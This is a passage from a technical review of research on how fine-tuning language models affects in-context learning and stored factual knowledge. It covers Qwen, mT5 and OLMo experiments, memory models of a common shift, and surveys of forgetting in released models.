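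*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) also derives conditions under which fine-tuning harms or helps in-context learning. On the features from the original training, attention to the correct feature keeps growing during fine-tuning, but performance can still fall because interference from incorrect features may grow faster.

The training loss contained no few-shot prompts, so nothing encouraged the network to keep using them. This is another objection, but ordinary fine-tuning data has much the same gap. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction datasets and found that few of their examples depended on context supplied by the user. It suggests that models learn from such data to give the user's text less weight. Marking the context-dependent examples during fine-tuning improved performance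 on tasks that require context.

Adding demonstrations to the training prompts helps only if researchers choose them well. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this with four open models on translation, database queries and a related language task. Models trained with randomly chosen demonstrations gained little from relevant ones later. Those trained with very similar demonstrations did worse when no close match was available and copied answers from the prompt more often. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations avoided both problems.

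Training on few-shot prompts can also weaken what the network has stored. Sungyoon Lee (2025), in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, reduced linear attention to two numbers: the strength of a stored average task and the influence of the demonstrations. Training on prompts with good demonstrations increased both at first. Later, the influence of the demonstrations kept growing while the strength of the stored task fell to zero. Full fine-tuning on zero-shot prompts had the reverse effect, but in both cases the network lost the ability that its training prompts did not require.

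### A test on a language model

Lee and colleagues looked for the same effects in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, with worked reasoning written by another model and no demonstrations in the prompts. They used LoRA on the query, key and value matrices together or on one kind at a time, then tested each version with no demonstrations and with seven. The table gives accuracy in percent for humanities and for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM):

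| What they tuned | Humanities, 0 | Humanities, 7 | STEM, 0 | STEM, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| All three | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Values | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Values, with few-shot loss | 69.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Queries | 66.1 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| Keys | 66.4 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 74.1 |

Before fine-tuning on humanities, seven demonstrations raised the model's humanities accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. After the researchers tuned all three matrices, demonstrations lowered it by 3.2 points. Fine-tuning also made demonstrations harmful on the training task in the linear network.

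The evidence that the query-key matrix is responsible is weaker. Lee and colleagues recommend tuning only the values to preserve general in-context learning. This preserved few-shot accuracy on STEM, but on humanities, demonstrations still lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Tuning only the queries or only the keys did less damage to few-shot humanities accuracy than tuning only the values, the opposite of what the linear theory suggests. But those versions also improved much less without demonstrations, so they may have done less damage simply because they changed less.

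Many of these differences are also small enough to be due to chance. The test had 1,000 questions across four categories, or about 250 in each, so an accuracy near 70% in any one category has a standard error of about 3 points. The errors reported in the paper are much smaller, mostly 0.1 to 0.3 points, because they reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

Task inference fits the STEM results for value tuning better than the other results. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but accuracy with seven demonstrations fell by only 0.4. The demonstrations therefore recovered most of the lost performance, as task inference predicts. When the researchers tuned all three matrices, few-shot STEM accuracy fell more than zero-shot accuracy did, and demonstrations did not help.

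Adding a few-shot loss produced the trade-off that the theory predicts. Compared with ordinary value tuning, accuracy with seven demonstrations rose by 0.6 points on humanities and fell by 6.1 points on STEM. Zero-shot STEM accuracy also fell, from 65.2% to 52.3%. The theory does not explain this drop, because in the linear network the few-shot loss adjusts only u, which has no effect on zero-shot predictions.

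The researchers also tested the models on choosing the range that contains the number of words in a question, a task the model was unlikely to have learned before. Without demonstrations, the original model scored 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With seven demonstrations, the version with tuned values scored 47.8% and the fully tuned version scored 46.6%. This difference is too small to show that either version had kept more of its ability to learn from a prompt.

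### Misread tasks and broken demonstrations

The wrong answers can help distinguish the two explanations. A model that mistakes the task for the fine-tuned one should give the kind of answer that fits the fine-tuned task. In the linear network, demonstrations instead pull the prediction away from the fine-tuned task's answer and towards zero. The Qwen results are only accuracies, so they don't show which kind of mistake the model made.

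Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) examined a fine-tuned model's answers in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned Google's 13-billion-parameter mT5 to judge whether one sentence follows from another and reply "True" or "False". They then gave it trivia questions, each preceded by one demonstration. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 90% of its replies were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two replies to more than 99% of requests for German translations.

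These replies look like the result of inferring the wrong task, and one demonstration may have been too little evidence to overcome a large shift in the prior. Wang and colleagues call the problem format specialization. They propose that the model learns the form of the answers before it learns how to choose between them. To test this, they shuffled the labels, which kept the form of the answers but removed any connection between the labels and the sentences. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients from real and shuffled labels pointed in almost the same direction. After 400 steps, their cosine similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

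Their remedy was to train in two stages. They first froze the model and trained a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable numbers placed before the input, which could learn the format. They then fine-tuned the model with the soft prompt in place and removed it when testing the model on other tasks. The model lost much less of its in-context learning ability than with ordinary fine-tuning, and did about as well on the new task. Most of the damage was therefore not necessary for learning the new task. But the soft prompt also changed how the second stage updated the weights, so this result doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning had only hidden the ability to use demonstrations or had partly destroyed it.

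## Can facts be hidden without the task being misread?

A model that replies "True" to a request for a German translation has mistaken the task. A fine-tuned model can also understand a question and answer it wrongly even though it still stores the right answer, as probably happened in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment. Palit and colleagues studied a similar case and worked out how training hides the facts.

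### Recall that collapses and returns

The researchers invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace and an employer. Each attribute had between 127 and 221 possible values, which they split randomly in half. The 2,000 people in set A had values only from one half, and the 2,000 in set B had values only from the other. They trained an eight-layer transformer on both sets until it recalled every fact, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people, with no old biographies in the data.

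When the new people's values came from both halves, recall of A and B fell slowly and steadily. When the values came only from B's half, recall of B barely fell at first, but recall of A dropped to 12% within about 50 steps. Recall of A then partly recovered as the network learned the new facts, although nobody from A appeared in the training data, before declining again to 29% after 1,200 steps. In a second network, which had feed-forward layers as most language models do, recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

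The first network still had most of the facts at its lowest point. For 86% of the facts in A, it ranked the right answer first among the more than 60 values in A's half. The right answers ranked below values from B's half.

### A memory with overlapping keys

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler memory. Each fact pairs a key, which stands for the question, with a value, which is the answer. The key of fact i is

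k_i = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e_i

where μ is a direction that all keys share, e_i is a random direction belonging to that fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part comes from the wording, since all questions about birthplaces look much alike.

A first weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state, h_i. A normalisation step then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, as transformers do in every layer. A second matrix, the readout, turns the result into a score for each possible answer. The main simulations used 32 answers split into two halves of 16, 128 facts in each set, and an α of 0.5.

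Learning a new fact b changes the first matrix along b's key, and this moves the hidden state of every fact whose key overlaps with it. An old fact a therefore moves at the rate

rate of change of h_a = −average over new facts b of (k_b · k_a) × δ_b

where δ_b is the gradient of b's error with respect to its hidden state. With many dimensions, the random parts of two keys are almost perpendicular, so k_b · k_a is close to α for every pair. This leaves

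rate of change of h_a ≈ −α × (average of δ_b)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact a, so all the old hidden states move together at a speed proportional to α.

The direction in which the old states move depends on what the new errors have in common. At first, the network spreads probability over both halves of the answers for unfamiliar people, but the right answers are all in B's half, so the errors all push probability towards that half. The readout is the same for every fact, so the common movement also raises the scores of B's half for every old fact. In the simulations, accuracy on A fell to 17%, but for 93% of A's facts the right answer still scored highest within A's half. When the new answers came from both halves, the old states still moved together nearly as far, but this pushed the scores for A's facts towards B's half only a tenth as much.

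### Why further training reverses the shift

Because the hidden state is normalised, adding the shift shrinks the part that belongs to each fact. In an invented example, a fact's own part has length 3 and the shift, perpendicular to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so after rescaling, the fact's own part is 60% as large as it would be without the shift.

At first this helps the network with the new facts. It is confidently wrong about the new people, so shrinking their own parts reduces the error, and the shift grows. Once it has learned the new facts, their own parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in the way. If s is the length of the shift and σ the length of a fact's own part, then

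speed of s = positive factor × α × (σ × γ_shared − s × γ_own)

Here γ_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the network's current predictions, and γ_own measures the same for each fact's own part. Early on, γ_shared is positive and γ_own is negative, so both terms make s grow. Then γ_shared drops to about zero, because the shared direction distinguishes the correct half of the answers but not the correct answer within that half. When γ_own becomes positive, s shrinks.

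This is slow because each new fact's error affects its own hidden state with a weight of only 1/128, while the part common to all the errors affects every state with a weight of 0.5. Without normalisation, the γ_own term disappears, and A never recovered in the simulations.

The transformer's timing fits this explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved its lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but by then the network had always learned 36% to 44% of the new facts. With fewer new people, the lowest point came later in the process of learning the facts about them, as it did in the simple memory.

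Recovery is incomplete for two reasons. Training reverses the shift more and more weakly as the errors on the new facts vanish. It also moves the hidden state of each old fact in a different direction, towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. Nothing reverses these individual movements, so they gradually add up to a lasting loss.

### Removing the shift

If the shift causes the collapse, removing it should restore recall of the facts. Palit and colleagues tested this in the simple memory by deleting the part of the weight change that acts on μ. When recall of A was at its lowest, the deletion raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the deletion raised it from 55% to 91%.

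In the transformer, subtracting the average change in scores over all of A's facts about the same attribute from each fact's scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the version with feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. An average over thousands of people can't supply each person's birthplace, so the network must have kept that information.

They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on 422 facts from an existing dataset, such as which company makes a product. It answered 87% correctly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers began with different tokens from the old answers. One set was about invented people with random employers, cities, countries and languages, and the other paired real products with makers the model did not know.

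The old questions had varied wording, so there was no single set of hidden states to average. The researchers instead edited the weights. From the change in each weight matrix, they removed the top singular direction, the single pattern that accounts for more of the change than any other. It typically held about 15% of the change's squared size. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| New facts | Step | Old facts, trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, trained | New facts, edited |
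|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. The edit also removed some of the new product facts, but it did more than return the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. When the edited model recalled 34% of the product facts, it recalled 88% of the old facts, whereas the unedited model had recalled 73% of the old facts when it recalled the same share of product facts, so most of the lost facts were still in the weights.

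Training alone brought back old facts only in the runs with invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest that in the product runs, the kind of product hints at its maker, so the shared direction keeps helping and training never removes the shift. This is plausible, but the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the study tested only one pretrained model.

Blocking the shift at every training step in the simple memory prevented the collapse but not lasting forgetting. After 5,000 steps, recall of A was 45%, compared with 51% without the intervention.

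### Is the shift a changed prior?

Palit and colleagues don't compare the common shift with a changed task prior, so the two readings below are an interpretation of their results.

On one reading, hiding facts and misreading the task are the same thing. The shift adds roughly a constant to the scores of one group of answers, which multiplies their odds against other answers by a roughly constant factor. Suppose that "Boston" is the right birthplace and is 50 times as probable as the best answer from the other half. A bias of 7 in log odds against Boston's half multiplies the odds against Boston by about 1,100, making it 22 times less probable than that rival. Boston's lead over the other cities in its own half does not change. A lower prior on the task would have the same effect if the "task" were to answer questions about people whose values come from A's half.

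The other reading is that the bias is a side effect of storing all the facts in shared weights. Recall of A returned while the network trained only on other people, which supports this reading. Under the mixture model of fine-tuning, it should not have returned, because training on texts that never involve a task keeps lowering that task's prior. This argument doesn't apply to the product facts, where recall never returned. The dependence on α also supports the shared-weights reading, because there is no reason for a prior over tasks to change faster when the keys overlap more.

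The two readings lead to different advice about prompts. If the bias is a changed prior, rewording the question or adding demonstrations should help. But the shift affects every prompt whose key contains the shared part, so ordinary rewording may not help even when the facts are intact. The small transformers failed on wordings held out from training, and OLMo failed on questions worded differently from the fine-tuning documents.

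A more carefully chosen prompt might still recover the facts. Palit and colleagues did not try demonstrations or compare several wordings of the same question. Since the right answer usually still ranks first within its half, a multiple-choice question that offers only answers from that half would be a promising test.

One change in the OLMo runs does look like task inference. In the first 25 to 30 steps, before the collapse, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. Before fine-tuning, the model got 54 questions wrong. For 47 of them, it ranked the right answer above every other possible answer, but ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. Every question it newly got right was among those 47. Fine-tuning on documents that state facts had apparently made the model more likely to infer that an answer should come next.

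### Earlier evidence of erasure

An earlier paper, *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), described a similar collapse as the erasure of a large portion of the pretraining knowledge. The researchers pretrained a transformer on biographies of 64,000 people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Performance on the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped only partly.

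They attributed it to changes in the feed-forward layers, because the attention patterns stayed stable and a small network without attention behaved similarly. Palit and colleagues also found that the weights that determine where attention goes carried little of the common shift, only 3% in the version with feed-forward layers. Both results suggest that fine-tuning mainly changed what the network retrieves about a person and had little effect on which words it uses to retrieve it.

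Zucchet and colleagues measured only the model's predictions, so their results don't show that the old knowledge was erased. They acknowledge in an appendix that the model kept some of it even when its average loss was close to that of a model with none. The later paper on the common shift, which Nicolas Zucchet co-wrote, shows how much knowledge can survive such a collapse. But the shift may not fully explain the earlier result. The answers for the new people in that experiment seem to have come from the same pools as those for the old people, and under that condition Palit and colleagues saw only a slow decline.

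### New facts and hallucinations

Work on hallucinations shows a slower kind of loss. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy did not fall.

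The researchers next taught the model which countries various invented places are in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million facts, the model's score on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers. With 10,000 facts, they also tried two intermediate kinds of name. Forgetting rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more similar to real places in the model's hidden states.

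A changed task prior does not easily explain this. The question template, the countries and the number of facts were the same for both kinds of name, so fine-tuning should have shifted the task prior by about the same amount in both cases. The two cases differed in how much the new keys overlapped with the old ones.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a memory model much like that of Palit and colleagues. The effect of new facts on an old one splits into a bias, which fades as the model learns the new facts, and a random part, which grows with the number of new facts and the squared overlap of their keys. The answers in their new facts were spread evenly over real countries, so there was little reason for a common shift towards one group of answers. The hidden states of old facts also moved relative to one another. Both findings resemble the slow erosion in Palit and colleagues'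 experiments more than the collapse.

However, the formula for the random part does not fit all the data. In the last layer, the hidden states of random identifiers still had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with those of real cities. If that is the relevant overlap, a million identifiers should interfere at least 20 times as much as 10,000 realistic names, by the formula's measure of accumulated overlap, but they caused less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it predicts the right order when the number of facts is fixed.

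Penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities, relative to a copy saved early in training, reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points. The model still learned 93% of the unknown facts, so learning them did not require losing the old ones. But Kaplan and colleagues concede that some of the loss may reflect worse recall of facts that are still stored. They didn't test whether brief retraining or an edit like the one Palit and colleagues made would bring the lost facts back.

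### How much do released models forget?

These experiments were designed to produce forgetting, so they don't show how much occurs in practice. Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in models that developers had released, using 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives some of their totals as percentages of questions, corrected for lucky guesses. "Known before" is the estimated share of questions whose answers the model knew before the further training, which is the most it could forget.

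| Model | Further training | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Following instructions | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following instructions | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| OpenMath2-8B | Mathematics | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

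Most of these models forgot a modest share of their earlier knowledge, and several gained more than they lost. OpenMath2 was the main exception, with more than half counted as forgotten. The smallest figures may be mostly noise, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness and could answer the same question differently the second time. Harmon and colleagues suspect that INTELLECT-2 had barely changed.

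The survey doesn't separate suppression from erasure. Some models trained on code reasoning gave a number when the answer should have been a letter, or put the answer inside a program, and the scoring could count such replies as forgetting. In the instruction-tuning comparisons, only the base model received worked examples of the answer format. Multiple-choice questions could hide other losses, because a common shift towards newly learned answers would do little to lower a score if none of those answers were among the options.

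One comparison shows that part of the measured loss was only apparent. When Harmon and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Coder models without worked examples, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, often because they wrapped their answers in code. They seemed to have forgotten much less when the prompt included a few examples.
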